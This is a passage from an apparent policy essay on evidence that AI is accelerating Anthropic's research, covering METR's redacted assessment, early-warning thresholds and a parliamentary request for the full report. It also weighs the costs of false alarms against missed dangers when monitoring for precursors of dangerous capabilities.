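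The public part of the evidence is a version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure.

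Anthropic could remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but recent internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. A forecaster who extrapolates public benchmark scores, the method that worked best in the past, may now be starting from figures months out of date.

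Faster progress also leaves less time to respond. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, a developer that tests its models every six months will see about as much progress between tests as it previously saw in eleven months. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took 15 months, would take about eight, so developers would have only eight months of warning.

Company thresholds depend on this kind of internal evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It asked Anthropic for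 indicators that would give earlier notice.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that one of its indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

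When an estimate is 1.97, small changes in method determine whether it reaches a factor of 2. A margin would help, as it does with elicitation. If the true factor might be 25% higher than the company's estimate, the company should start to act at an estimate of 1.6, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.

METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators need to be, and published its findings in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators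 of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Should companies disclose sooner?

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

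Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that a reason not to publish the material did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that legislators need the evidence to judge the risks to the country. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

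It is reasonable to worry that publishing precursors helps competitors. A precursor can be a new training method, and publishing the method shows rivals how to reproduce the ability. Even a bare announcement may help them, because it shows that an approach works. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, though it is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement contributed.

A company gives away less by publishing a model's test scores than by publishing its training methods. It could report that an internal model had reached a given level on a security test without saying how it had trained the model. Regulators could then prepare, while rivals would learn mainly that the level was attainable. If even the score is too sensitive to publish, the company could disclose it confidentially, which would address most of the concern, though the score could still leak. The EU code already takes this approach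 with safety frameworks, which signatories must give the AI Office unredacted.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

How many false alarms a monitor should accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose that responding costs F, that the response would prevent harm worth M if the alarm is genuine, and that the chance of this is p. Responding is worthwhile if

p × M > F

If one paper in a hundred is a true precursor, about 7% of the alarms raised by the illustrative reader described earlier are genuine. Responding to alarms is then worthwhile only if the harm prevented by responding to a genuine one is worth more than about 13 times the cost of a response.

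A small experiment easily meets that condition. Trying a new prompt on an existing model costs almost nothing, and even a large training run may be affordable. Thirteen training runs like R1's would cost about $4 million, excluding the base model. Davidson and colleagues cite roughly $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. This comparison leaves out researchers' time, and only groups with access to a strong model could do the work.

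Delaying or restricting a model is far more disruptive, so it requires stronger evidence, such as replicating the result on a current model. How much stronger depends partly on whether the developer can still correct the problem if it misses a dangerous capability before release. A company can withdraw a dangerous feature from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

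OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows the downside of a false alarm. In February 2019, the company withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and in November it released the model after finding no strong evidence of any. Outside researchers had to wait nine months for a model that turned out to do little harm.

Restricting access to a model can also make monitoring worse. Limited access to GPT-3 was one reason nobody promptly measured what the AI Dungeon players had found. A developer that restricts a model because it may be dangerous should still give outside testers access, or the model's dangerous abilities may go unnoticed.
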